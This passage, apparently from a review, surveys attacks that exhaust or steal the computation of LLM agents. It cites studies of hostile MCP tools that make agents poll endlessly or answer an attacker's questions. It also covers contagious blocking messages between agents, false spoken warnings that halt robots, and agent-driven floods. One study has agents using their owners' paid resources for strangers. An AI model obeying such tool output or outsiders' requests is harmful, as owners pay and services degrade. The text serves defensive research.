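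Codex found 50 of the 68 failures when given each project's full code and three minutes to examine it. It used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan and hit the time limit or an error in 75 projects, so it might have found more of the failures with more time.

Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading code. They do not report triggering any of the loops, and they do not say how the developers responded. Their evidence is therefore weaker than that from AgentDoS, which stopped the agents it tested. A capable model might exit many of these loops after a few turns, though users have separately reported agents that kept running with no attacker involved.

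Hou and colleagues confirmed a failure in only 0.7% of the projects in their study, compared with 80% of the agents in Luo and colleagues' AgentDoS study. These figures are weak evidence of which flaw is more common, because Luo and colleagues chose well-known agents with web interfaces and attacked each for hours, whereas Hou and colleagues scanned thousands of mostly unselected projects for one specific error.

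### What the model adds to an old kind of bug

Missing limits are an old problem in software. A security checklist from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) already includes limits on the size and number of each user's files, so that no single user can fill the storage. Some flaws in agent software don't involve the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-33232* (2026) describes a flaw in AutoGPT's server that let anyone fill the disk without logging in. The AutoGPT records on downloads and videos don't mention a prompt either, because a user can set up the blocks directly.

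Adding a model changes how an attacker reaches the faulty code and who sets how much work it does. In an ordinary web application, the attacker has to find the right form or address and supply a value that the code accepts. An agent's user only has to describe the result in a sentence, and the model chooses the tool and fills in the values. In one agent that Luo and colleagues tested, a tool downloads the page at every address on a list that the model writes and keeps all the pages in memory. The developer set no limit on the number of downloads, so a user can ask for the same large page a thousand times and the tool will fetch it again each time.

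An attack can also fail because the model chooses a different tool or requests too little. AgentDoS found 20 of its 36 flaws only by rewriting its requests. Attackers therefore have less precise control than with a direct web request, but they need to know much less about the software.

Screening requests for malicious content is unlikely to help much, because downloading files and searching databases are what these agents are for. Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker can also leave the request that causes the failure to someone else. If the attacker fills the disk almost completely, the next user's ordinary download stops the agent and appears in the logs as the cause.

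## Customers who overuse a vendor's agent, and tools that steal computation

Many vendors sell an agent for a flat fee but pay the model provider for each token, so a customer who can exhaust a vendor's machine can often exhaust the vendor's budget too. Suppose a vendor charges $30 a month, and a customer runs 100 tasks that cost the vendor 10 cents each. The vendor keeps $20. If the customer makes every task cost four times as much, the vendor spends $40 and loses $10. For a monthly fee F, m tasks a month and an ordinary cost of c per task, the vendor loses money once consumption rises by a factor of more than F/(m·c), which is 3 in this example.

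*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious customer could deliberately raise consumption. In the study, the vendor lets customers propose their own MCP tools. The customer supplies a tool that reports whether some operation in the vendor's service has finished, then asks the agent to do an ordinary task and confirm that the operation is complete. The tool reports the true status, and neither the tool nor the request contains an instruction to check repeatedly. The vendor controls everything else, including the model, the other tools and the service.

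### A check that stays unfinished

In the main example, the customer asks the agent to create a channel for a team, post a message and confirm that the team's directory has finished synchronising. The agent creates the channel, posts the message and calls the status tool. If other people or programs are still changing the directory, the tool correctly reports that updates remain. The agent then keeps checking, and the vendor pays for each check.

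Yu and colleagues compare three conditions:

- A clean run uses the original request and the vendor's existing tools.
- A quiet run adds the status tool and the request for confirmation, but no updates are outstanding.
- A churn run uses the same tool and request while updates are outstanding.

Dividing the calls in a churn run by those in a clean run gives the total increase. Dividing by the calls in a quiet run instead isolates the effect of the updates, because it leaves out the extra check that any request for confirmation would cause.

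A set of tests with the model Qwen3.8-27B shows how the parts depend on each other. The host allowed 40 model turns per run, the status tool was always available, and the figures are medians of three runs:

| Request | Updates to the directory | All tool calls | Calls to the status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | Continuing | 4 | 0 |
| Task and confirmation | None | 5 | 1 |
| Task and confirmation | Ten, then none | 37 | 33 |
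| Task and confirmation | Continuing | 40 | 36 |

Without the request for confirmation, the agent had no reason to use the status tool. When the researchers kept the request but removed the tool, the agent stopped after seven calls because nothing kept reporting unfinished work. With both in place but no updates, the agent needed only one status check. The two parts depended less on each other in some further tests, where a tool description that stressed completion sometimes led the agent to call the tool without any added request.

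The simulated directory received an update every three seconds and took four seconds to apply each one, so its queue grew by five updates a minute and could never empty. A real directory that fell behind like this would be a problem for its owner even without an attacker. The run with ten updates is more realistic, and it still took 37 calls. The queue needed roughly 40 to 50 seconds to clear, so the agent must have checked every one or two seconds. An agent that waited a minute between checks would have needed one or two calls.

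Yu and colleagues also tried a tool that tests only whether the directory has applied the changes that existed at the first check. With this tool, the agent stopped after 22 calls, even though newer updates kept arriving.

### From 5 calls to 200

With a limit of 200 iterations, Qwen's tool calls in the channel example rose from 5 to 200 in all three repetitions, a 40-fold increase. The channel and the message existed at the end of every run. With a limit of 40 turns, the increase on a similar task was eightfold, so the size of the increase depends mainly on where the host ends the run. Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek V4 Flash also made about 200 calls, but Claude Sonnet 5 stopped on its own after 26.

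Sonnet nevertheless produced the largest increase in the study, 93.88-fold, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates simulated apps. An ordinary run made 29 API requests, and two attacked runs had a median of 2,722.5. This comparison rests on three runs and counts requests to the apps, not calls to the model. The host allowed only 60 interactions with the apps' environment, so the agent must have averaged about 45 requests per interaction, presumably through loops in code it wrote. The token bill therefore probably grew much less than 94-fold.

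Across five sets of business tasks, the geometric mean increase was 10.3-fold. It was 19.3-fold for Qwen, 17.8-fold for DeepSeek, 8.1-fold for Nemotron and 4.1-fold for Sonnet. These averages are skewed upwards because, for several sets, Yu and colleagues report the largest count under attack instead of the median. The smallest increases, between 1.4- and 1.7-fold, came from a task that already needed 28 to 40 calls under a limit of 40 model turns, which left little room for more.

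In a smaller experiment with Qwen and Sonnet, the median churn run used 8.7 times as many tokens as a clean run, or 1.62 times as many if repeated input is counted only once. With a good cache discount, the vendor's cost would rise by a factor somewhere between the two. The threshold for the $30 subscription is 3, so whether the vendor loses money could depend on caching.

Yu and colleagues chose the tasks and simulated the status service. In most of the tests, their software held the status at "pending" or "complete" without synchronising anything, and they ran none of the tests on a vendor's live service. Their checks also cover only the original task. The agent never obtained the confirmation the customer asked for. A customer with a busy directory might send the same request in good faith, so the vendor would have trouble proving abuse from one such run.

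### Free access passed on to other people

Some people break a vendor's terms to get computation. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that let other software use the free model access on a provider's website or app, in breach of the provider's terms. One program it mentions, Chipotlai Max, turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a model for coding tools, so Chipotle would pay for the computation used for other people's programming.

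Hou and colleagues, who also built the loop scanner IAL-Scan, studied source code rather than live traffic. They searched GitHub and found 5,181 candidate projects, then kept those whose code accepts a request from another program, passes it to a free service and returns the answer. They used Codex to trace much of the code and reviewed every project it selected. Together with an earlier hand-picked set, this gave 513 projects with 1,588 separate routes to 64 services. The researchers also checked 100 rejected projects and found two that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 90 more, though two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

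Of the 513 projects, 477 (93%) appeared in 2026, including 78 in August, 91 in September and 84 in October. Copying accounts for part of this growth, since 283 projects contain code older than the project itself. Most projects attract little interest. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and the ten most popular had 89% of all stars. DeepSeek's website was the most common source of free access, with 105 projects, followed by Gemini's (86), Qwen's (57) and ChatGPT's (37).

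These figures show that many of the programs can exceed a personal allowance, but they don't measure how many tokens the projects consumed or how much the providers lost. About 19% of the routes can choose among several accounts, so an operator can use far more than one person's share while each account stays within its own limit. The free plan for Kiro, a coding product, includes 50 credits a month, so an operator with 20 accounts would have 1,000. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, shared accounts or redistribution.

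The operator gets free computation to use for private projects, give away or sell. The people who connect to the program get cheap or free answers, although the operator may be able to read everything they send. Hou and colleagues cite a case at Kilo Code, a coding-agent company, where attackers created thousands of accounts to collect free credits, then resold the accounts or charged other people for access through them. The study also cites the payment company Stripe, which suspected abuse of multiple accounts in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies.

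In freeloading, the provider loses money because the wrong person receives the agent's work. Unlike in OverServe, the requests may be short and useful, and no agent has to do more work than its task needs.

### The resale market

*Free tokens for sale*, by the login-security company Okta, describes more than half a dozen services that advertise this kind of access on underground forums and messaging platforms. One of them, Poison Claude, offers "unlimited" tokens in plans that count only prompts. According to its advertisements, it relies on free bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives to new users of its model platform. A configuration error by the operators revealed that the service had nearly 900 active users, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*.

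Another service claims to rely on credits for start-ups, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. Operators use automated programs to register fake accounts, pool the credits and send customers' prompts through the accounts. The plans resemble an honest vendor's flat fee. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* notes that a buyer's allotted requests can use any number of tokens. A heavy user costs the reseller less than they would cost an honest vendor, because someone else supplied the credits.

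Other sellers trade in stolen logins. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes sellers on the messaging service Telegram who offer round-the-clock support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. The owner of a stolen account may receive the bill. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists three recent losses from stolen AI access: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at an AI testing organisation and $25,000 for a software architect. Okta sells products against such fraud, so it has an interest in publicising the problem. Even the smallest of these losses is thousands of times the cost of the most expensive hostile-tool runs in published experiments, which was a few dollars.

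### A tool that gives the agent someone else's work

An attacker can also obtain computation without an account or a password. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built an MCP tool that makes an agent answer the attacker's questions at the expense of the agent's owner. When the agent calls the tool, the tool does its advertised job but holds back the result and returns an unrelated question. The agent mistakes the question for part of its task, works out an answer and calls the tool again. The tool then sends the answer to the attacker's server and returns the saved result. The hostile currency converter in *Beyond Max Tokens* also delayed its result, but the text it made the agent write was useless to everyone.

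Zhang and colleagues gave the agents research, browsing and file tasks from two public test sets, GAIA and GPQA. The stolen work consisted of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 school and professional subjects. The paper's headline success rate, 77.25%, applies only to DeepSeek V3.1, averaged over three agent set-ups and both sets of tasks. On GAIA tasks in a single set-up, the rates for the four models were:

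| Model | Success on the attacker's questions | Published MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 65.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.6% | 83.4% |

All four models are now old. They gave the attacker noticeably worse results than they give when asked directly, and the researchers tested nothing harder than these exam questions. They suggest that an attacker could send each question to several victims and take the most common answer. That would also multiply what the victims pay for each usable answer.

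On average, one stolen answer used 18.62% as many tokens as an ordinary request and added about three seconds. The share ranged from about 6% to 30%, depending on the model, the agent and the length of the ordinary task. With DeepSeek on GAIA tasks, one exam question used 8,888 tokens, many of them from sending the history again.

The owner would struggle to notice such an amount. An agent may take a short route to an answer one day and a long one the next, so token use varies widely even without an attack. Qwen's average use on GAIA tasks fell from 50,280 tokens to 45,335 while the hostile tool was active. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in browser tasks the tool could obtain up to eight answers in a row before token use left its normal range.

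They also conclude that the user's own task hardly suffers, but their results only partly support this. With one of the agents, Pydantic-AI, accuracy fell by 7 to 25 percentage points in six of seven comparisons.

Reviewing the complete record after a run can expose the attack. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model directly whether a record showed an attack through a tool, it identified 61% of the attacked runs on average and cleared 95% of the clean ones. When they asked more broadly about unnecessary work, it identified nearly all the attacked runs but also flagged 81% of the clean ones. An owner unfamiliar with the attack would ask something like the broader question, which produces too many false alarms to be much use.

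MCP has a feature called sampling that lets a tool server ask the host to run the model on the server's behalf. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team, found that an attacker can abuse this feature to use the victim's model quota for unrelated work. *MalTool* (2026) describes tools that run their own workloads on the agent's processor or graphics card. The paper classes this as an attack on availability because it slows the agent's real tasks, though it arguably also weakens the agent's integrity.

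### An outsider who simply asks

Some agents will give away computation without any hostile tool. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of request from an attacker. One asked the agent to hand over a resource, such as a secret key for a paid service or access to a graphics card, and the other asked the agent to use that resource for the attacker's purposes. Across four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first kind succeeded in only 3.4% to 7.6% of tests, but the second succeeded in 70.0% to 89.6%. When the attacker wanted quotas, budgets or running time, the rate was 79.3% to 93.9%.

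The tests used 900 requests in a simulated environment. Each request reached the agent as a single user message, so the agent may have had little reason to suspect that it came from an outsider. Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack on two of their own agents in real services. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one agent used its paid model access to run an evaluation for a stranger but did not reveal the key. In a group chat on Lark, a workplace application, the other agent trained a model for the attacker on the available graphics cards.

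The proposed defence uses ordinary code to decide whether a request is permitted. A small model first identifies the resource the request would use and what it would do with it. The code then looks up the requester's verified identity in a fixed list of permissions, ignoring any claim of authority in the message. In OpenClaw with DeepSeek, this lowered the attacker's success rate from 84.1% to 23.6%, while the agent's success rate on authorised tasks fell only slightly, from 90.4% to 89.3%. Many of the remaining failures involved private information. The attacker's success rate was lower for the resources relevant here, at 19.3% for quotas and budgets and 12.7% for computing hardware.

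### Harm, free computation and resale

An attacker who wants to harm a rival gains nothing from the tokens themselves. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and colleagues assume such an attacker for their hostile OpenClaw skill, which is meant only to raise the victim's costs and slow its system. The malicious customer in OverServe pays for a subscription and gets a finished task. These attackers want to waste as much as they can for each dollar they spend, so the amplification factor is a fair measure of their success.

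Someone who steals computation wants useful answers and wants the owner to keep paying without noticing. The ratio of attacked to ordinary consumption may therefore stay close to 1, as it did in many LeechHijack runs, even if the theft continues for months. The total number of stolen tokens is a better measure of the damage than this ratio.

LeechHijack is also an inefficient way to steal. Suppose that an exam question takes 300 tokens when someone asks a model directly but 7,000 inside a victim's agent, and that tokens cost $1 per million. A million stolen answers would save the attacker $300 and cost the victims $7,000. A stolen login or a pool of free accounts gives the attacker full control over the prompt and uses no tokens to process another person's history. This may be why the trade Okta describes relies on accounts and credits instead of hostile tools.

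Resellers have the clearest gain and the strongest evidence, which includes advertisements, prices and paying customers. They may also earn money from the prompts that pass through their services, which Okta, citing the publication ChinaTalk, describes as an important source of additional revenue. The evidence for sabotage by a rival and for theft through a hostile tool comes instead from researchers who attacked their own test systems.

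Which pricing change would help also depends on the attacker's motive. If a vendor charged by usage instead of a flat fee, the malicious customer in OverServe would pay for every extra check and could no longer do harm. The change would not help someone whose login has been stolen, because the thief's requests would still appear on the owner's bill.

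## Robots that stop and agents that flood other services

Most of the attacks described so far make an agent do unnecessary work at its owner's expense. An attacker can also stop an agent from working, or use it to overload someone else's service. In both cases, the cost of running the agent is a poor measure of the harm.

### Halting a robot with a false warning

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) study robots in which a language model chooses the actions. The robot's microphone feeds a speech-to-text program, and the host puts the transcript into the model's input along with a camera image and the current task. If a bystander shouts at the robot to stop, the model should stop it. An attacker can therefore halt the robot without a jailbreak by getting a similar sentence into the transcript, for instance by hiding a cheap speaker nearby or breaking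 into a transcription service that serves a whole fleet.

The researchers simulated a home robot with 25 actions, such as going to a place, picking up an object, alerting a person and stopping. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room and a household task, such as fetching a baby's bottle, and chose the next action. They inserted one of 15 short warnings, in English or Chinese, into the transcript. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and two open models, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

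Direct orders to stop worked better than reports of a hazard. Averaged over all models and test conditions, the best order halted the robot in 33.9% of trials, while six of the seven hazard reports did so in fewer than 5%. The exception was a report of an overheating motor, which halted it in 10.9%. Steinberg and Gal suggest this is because the model can check the camera image for a spill on the floor but can't see the motor's temperature. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gas leak is also invisible and reporting one halted the robot in only 3.8% of trials.

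Combining different warnings was much more effective than repeating one. The table shows how often the six strongest warnings stopped the robot:

| Model | One warning | Same warning three times | Three different warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 95.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.3% | 29.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% |

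Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. This is sound when the warnings come from separate sensors, but here the attacker supplies them all. The models' written reasoning gives the hypothesis some support. When two different warnings stopped the robot, the reasoning mentioned at least two kinds of signal in 63% of cases, compared with 46% when the same warning came twice. The paper puts the advantage of using different warnings as high as eightfold, but the figures in the table give a factor of only 1.2 to 2.7.

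Safety training does not seem to be the main cause, at least in Qwen. A version with most of its safety training removed stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. The weakness probably comes from a general tendency to follow instructions.

### Ignoring false warnings and missing true ones

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to distrust what it hears. Steinberg and Gal compared seven sets of instructions, using the five strongest warnings. They counted a trial as disrupted if the model stopped, alerted a person or merely acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. The figures below are averages over the four models:

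| Instruction to the model | Stopped | Disrupted in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Be cautious but do not stop completely | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Verify the reasoning in four steps | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Require three signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

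Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable prevented most of the stops, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Under this instruction, the attack stopped GPT-5 Nano in only 1.7% of trials, but the model responded to only 0.6% of genuine hazards.

The trade-off follows from what the model can observe. Suppose that it decides only from the words of a warning, w, and that an attacker can use the same words as an honest bystander. Then:

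P(stop | w, real hazard) = P(stop | w, false alarm)

Any rule that lowers the right-hand side lowers the left-hand side by the same amount. The system needs evidence that differs between the two cases to tell them apart, such as a reading from the motor's temperature sensor or a voice check before transcription. The instruction to obey only registered voices had little effect because the model receives only text and cannot recognise a voice.

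The camera image provides separate evidence, but instructing the models to check it had mixed results. Gemini's stop rate fell from 71% to 13% and GPT-5 Nano's from 70.4% to 10.4%, while InternVL's rose from 45% to 71%.

Some defences mainly changed the form of the disruption. When told to treat all audio as unreliable, Qwen stopped in 10% of trials but acknowledged the warning in another 88%, typically writing that it would ignore the alert and carry on. Each acknowledgement replaces one useful action. However, Qwen often does this without any attack, and Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of the combined 98% to the false warnings. The practical effect also depends on how often the attacker speaks, since a robot that loses one action in twenty is slower but still usable.

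The attack also stopped the robot more often when the operator's commands and background speech both reached the model as audio. Across all the warnings and instructions, it stopped the robot in 4.9% to 14.0% of these trials, compared with 2.2% to 3.9% when the commands arrived as text on a separate channel.

All these results come from simulation. The researchers put the warnings directly into the transcript and did not test a physical robot or a hidden speaker. They acknowledge that an attacker close enough to place a speaker could also unplug the robot or block its path. An attack through a shared transcription service would be more serious, because it needs no physical access and could reach many robots at once.

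### A loss of service that costs almost nothing

A false warning adds only a few tokens. If each decision uses 2,000 input tokens, a five-token warning adds 0.25%. Once the robot has stopped, the host may not call the model again, so the owner's token bill can fall while a warehouse loses hours of work. The amplification factor would then be below 1.

Denial of wallet raises the owner's costs while the service stays available, and an attack that stops a robot does the reverse. An attack that keeps a robot acknowledging warnings falls between the two, because the owner pays the usual price for each decision and gets no work in return. A monitor that checks only for unusually high token use would miss both attacks on robots.

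FreezeVLA, another attack in Steinberg and Gal's review of earlier work, also stops a robot without consuming extra resources. It makes small, optimised changes to the camera image so that the robot's model writes the token that ends its output. It succeeded in 76.2% of attempts. Engorgio instead delayed that token.

### A blocking message that spreads between agents

In a group of agents, a single message can stop other agents besides the one that first receives it. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as blocked if, from some point on, it gives only the reply that the attacker intended. The attack uses a message that makes the agent give a reply with the same effect as the message itself. The agent therefore blocks itself again at the next step and passes the instruction to every agent it can talk to.

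In theory, the message eventually blocks every agent connected to the first one, directly or through other agents, as long as each agent reproduces it faithfully. The message itself causes the repetition, unlike the infinite loops described earlier, which come from agent code. A limit on the number of turns would stop either one.

The researchers built groups of three, five and ten agents with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks, and gave the message to a random member. They used four now-outdated models and ran ten trials for each combination. When every agent could see the shared conversation, the attack blocked between 22% and 100% of the group. In groups of ten, the range was 30% to 92%. The attack peaked in fewer than two turns on average. These averages were identical for all the models and both frameworks, so the speed probably depends on how the group shares messages.

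The CORBA paper compares the attack with an ordinary instruction to repeat an action and ask the other agents to do the same. It reports that CORBA outperformed this instruction, but in these shared conversations CORBA blocked a larger share of agents in 14 of 24 combinations and a smaller share in eight, including all six that used GPT-3.5-Turbo.

CORBA's advantage is clearer when each agent can talk only to certain others. In that setup, it blocked 57% to 98% of agents, compared with 32% to 82% for the ordinary instruction, and did better in all 20 combinations. It spread fastest in groups where one central agent connected all the others, reaching its peak in about four turns. A coordinator that passes messages between workers, a common design, would occupy the same central position.

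Zhou, Li and colleagues present CORBA as an attack on both availability and computing resources, but their main results count only blocked agents and turns. A blocked agent that keeps writing still uses tokens, but if its replies are short, it may use fewer than it would for real work. The frameworks are real software, but the agents were conversing in a test and had no outside users.

There is much less evidence from deployed agents. Shapira and colleagues' loop between two OpenClaw agents ended after about an hour in the attempt described earlier, but *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) reports that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. If the longer duration is right, the loop averaged at most 6,700 tokens a day, about half the input of the smallest ordinary request in the Clawdrain tests. Agents that exchange few messages can keep a loop going for days while using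 few tokens.

### Agents as a source of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, the requests come from many machines at once. Attackers have traditionally gained control of these machines by infecting them with malware. *Mobius Injection* (Liang et al., 2026) describes AbO-DDoS, an attack that uses other people's agents instead.

The attack starts with a message that an agent receives from another agent or reads while working. When the agent acts on the message, the result triggers the same action again, with no stopping condition. Each time, the agent sends new requests to a model provider or another service. It can also pass the message to other agents, which then do the same. Liang adds that the text can grow more complex each time an agent processes it, so later requests use more resources.

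The researchers tested three OpenClaw-style agents and three coding agents, combined with 12 models. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow down machine-learning systems, a single agent made up to 51 times as many calls as normal. With several agents under attack, the 95th percentile of response time, within which 95% of requests finish, rose up to 229-fold. An increase that large would turn two seconds into more than seven and a half minutes. Typical increases were presumably smaller.

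Response time can rise far more than traffic does. In a simple queue where requests arrive at random, the average response time is:

W = s / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time to process one request and ρ is the share of the service's capacity in use. At 50% of capacity, W is twice s. At 99.5%, it is 200 times s, so nearly doubling the traffic makes responses 100 times slower. In this model, the 95th percentile response time rises by the same factor. The factor of 229 may therefore be largely due to the target having little spare capacity. A large provider could absorb the same number of requests with hardly any delay. The formula also fits the finding that the effect grew faster than the number of agents under attack.

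These experiments used real agent software and current models, so they are more realistic than the simulated robot, but they did not record an outage at a working service. They also did not establish whether an attacker could reach enough agents outside a laboratory. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study attacks that could recruit agents on a large scale without choosing the victims in advance, which would give an attacker enough agents for a flood.

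The owners of the agents pay for part of such a flood, but each may lose too little to notice. Suppose 10,000 agents each send a service ten requests an hour, and an attack multiplies that rate by 51. Each agent then sends 510 requests an hour. At a tenth of a cent per request, this costs its owner 51 cents an hour. The service receives 5.1 million requests an hour instead of 100,000.

The requests also come from real accounts and may look like ordinary agent work, so the service would have trouble telling them from legitimate traffic. If it blocks the accounts, it cuts off paying customers who did nothing wrong. If it slows every account, customers whose agents are not under attack also wait.

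Shared components inside an agent system have a similar weakness. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports that attackers can slow down safety checkers that are language models, which delays every agent that depends on them.

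## Runaway bills with no attacker

Most published reports of agents overspending in ordinary use describe accidents in which a tool kept failing or an instruction had no stopping point, and the agent kept running until somebody saw the bill. The best-documented accidents cost between about $200 and $6,500. The thefts of AI access that Okta reports cost far more, but those criminals took over accounts and didn't need to make an agent run up extra usage.

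### Sixty-three overruns in open-source software

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 110 entries, dating from 2023 to April 2026, found by searching the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent frameworks and tools for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit". In 63 of them, a user reported an actual overrun. In another 28, a project's maintainers admitted that a cost control was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for such a control and 5 are borderline.

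The paper sorts all 110 entries, including those that aren't confirmed overruns, into eight groups by cause:

| Cause | Entries | Frameworks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | A failing step runs again and again |
| Cost observability | 22 | 9 | The software hides or miscounts what a run costs |
| Context amplification | 13 | 7 | The model's input keeps growing |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 | Stored data grows and raises costs |
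| Missing budget control | 12 | 6 | The framework has no working limit on total spending |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Several sub-agents spend from one budget at once |
| Dropped provider options | 6 | 3 | The framework discards settings meant for the model provider |
| Multimodal amplification | 6 | 2 | Images or other media take up far too many tokens |

A retry loop can become expensive even if each attempt is cheap. A failing step that costs 3 cents and repeats every ten seconds runs 8,640 times a day and costs $259. Two entries describe a loop in Claude Code in which the host kept compacting the history, and one user spent $235 in four days. Users filed at least ten more reports of the same loop between August and December 2025, so a single entry can represent many affected users.

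In Mastra, an agent framework, the component that monitors the agent sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in one call during runs with many tool calls. A call of that size would cost $2.50 at $1.25 per million tokens. An entry about media describes a single image, encoded as text, that caused a 31-fold context overflow.

In delegation fan-out, a timing error lets sub-agents overspend a shared budget. Suppose three sub-agents share a budget of 60 units and each needs a call that uses 23. If all three check the budget before any of them records its usage, each sees 60 units remaining and goes ahead, and together they use 69. When Khan reproduced this error with real model calls, the sub-agents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. The excess grows with the number of sub-agents, and a hundred of them could use 2,300 units.

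Some of the other causes make an overrun harder to notice or stop. Khan cites four reports of incomplete usage figures in Pydantic AI, another framework. A program that adds up such figures will record less than the owner has to pay. If a framework drops a developer's settings, a limit on output length may never reach the provider and so have no effect. Where a framework has no budget control, developers often limit the number of steps instead, which does not cap the price of each step. Storage amplification presumably includes the agents in *Agents of Chaos* whose memory files grew with every conversation.

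One user of Danswer, an open-source assistant for searching company documents, reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, the largest loss in the catalogue. It accounts for most of the recorded total, which is therefore probably only a few thousand dollars. The true total is higher because many users gave no amount.

Khan found no case in which developers prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but this is expected in a collection of overruns, since people rarely report the ones that were prevented. Maintainers fixed several faults on the day they learned of them, which suggests that the missing check was often easy to add. Faults caused by growing histories were harder to fix. One in the framework smolagents stayed open for more than 13 months, and a maintainer declined to shorten the history because doing so would introduce silent errors. Hosts that delete old tool results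 face the same problem.

### How reliable the catalogue is

A second person labelled the entries without seeing the original labels. The paper measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of entries on which the two raters agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. The agreement expected by chance was about 35%, which gives a kappa of 0.837. By the usual convention, this is almost perfect agreement.

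The kappa of 0.837 measures agreement on four labels: a fault that developers had fixed, a fault they had not fixed, a maintainer's comment and a feature request. The two fault labels cover 82 of the 110 entries, but Khan counts only 63 as confirmed overruns. That count comes from a separate grouping, although the paper sometimes describes the two schemes as one. The kappa therefore does not show that a second person would also have counted 63 confirmed overruns.

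The raters agreed much less on the eight causes, with a kappa of 0.44. They reliably identified only cost observability (0.78) and multimodal amplification (0.65), so the other counts in the table are rough. The paper calls the eight groups exploratory.

Khan also warns that the catalogue does not measure how common overruns are. It shows that they recur in independently developed projects, but the search used to build it looked for projects with signs of budget problems and left out closed products such as Cursor. A second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without search terms about cost, partly addresses this. Of these projects, 12 had at least one report that would qualify. Only one person rated these reports, and many of the ratings are based on a title and a first comment.

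Neither sample includes the number of agent runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, but the number of frameworks and users also grew, so Khan does not treat the increase as evidence that overruns are becoming more frequent.

### Loops in a live test environment

Bug reports often begin with the bill, but the two-week experiment in *Agents of Chaos* shows more clearly how a loop starts, because the researchers could watch the agents and read their logs.

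In one accidental loop, an agent instructed to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, because the instruction included no stopping condition. The researchers first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, then restricted it to unread messages. Refining the instruction took several days.

The researchers started the other loops on purpose in the four tests described earlier, using ordinary requests from people who did not own the agents. The agents stopped by themselves in three of the tests, but there is no record that the background scripts in the remaining test ever stopped.

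The longest conversation, the hour-long exchange between two agents, probably cost very little. At Gemini 2.5 Pro prices, its reported total of roughly 60,000 tokens would cost 8 cents if all were input and 60 cents if all were output. The agents also created more work for themselves. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote a skill for it, and one of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

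This exchange took place on 8 February, two days before an OpenClaw update fixed a fault that often kept scheduled jobs from running. A loop that depends on such jobs might last longer on the repaired version. But Shapira and colleagues observed that agents rarely scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to, and that people initiated most of the agents' actions, so such an agent may need an outside prompt to start a long loop.

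A false alarm inspired these tests. A user had been prompting two agents every few messages, but their owner thought the agents were stuck answering each other, panicked, and shut one of them down. So even an owner who is watching may be unable to tell a runaway loop from a long conversation, and a hasty reaction can itself interrupt the service.

The mail server failed after ten attachments of 10 megabytes each, a total of 100 megabytes, or 0.5% of an agent's 20-gigabyte disk. The server must have reached some much lower limit, presumably in the mail system. A large disk gives little protection if one component the agent depends on has a small quota.

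### A cloud bill of $6,531

An agent with access to a cloud account can run up a large bill by renting machines, even if it uses few tokens. The best-known case of 2026 involved DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) gives a first-hand account.

On 9 May, an account that described itself as a friendly AI agent asked DN42's administrators to register it. Its owner wanted an index of the network. The deadline was the following week, when the agent's Amazon Web Services (AWS) key would expire.

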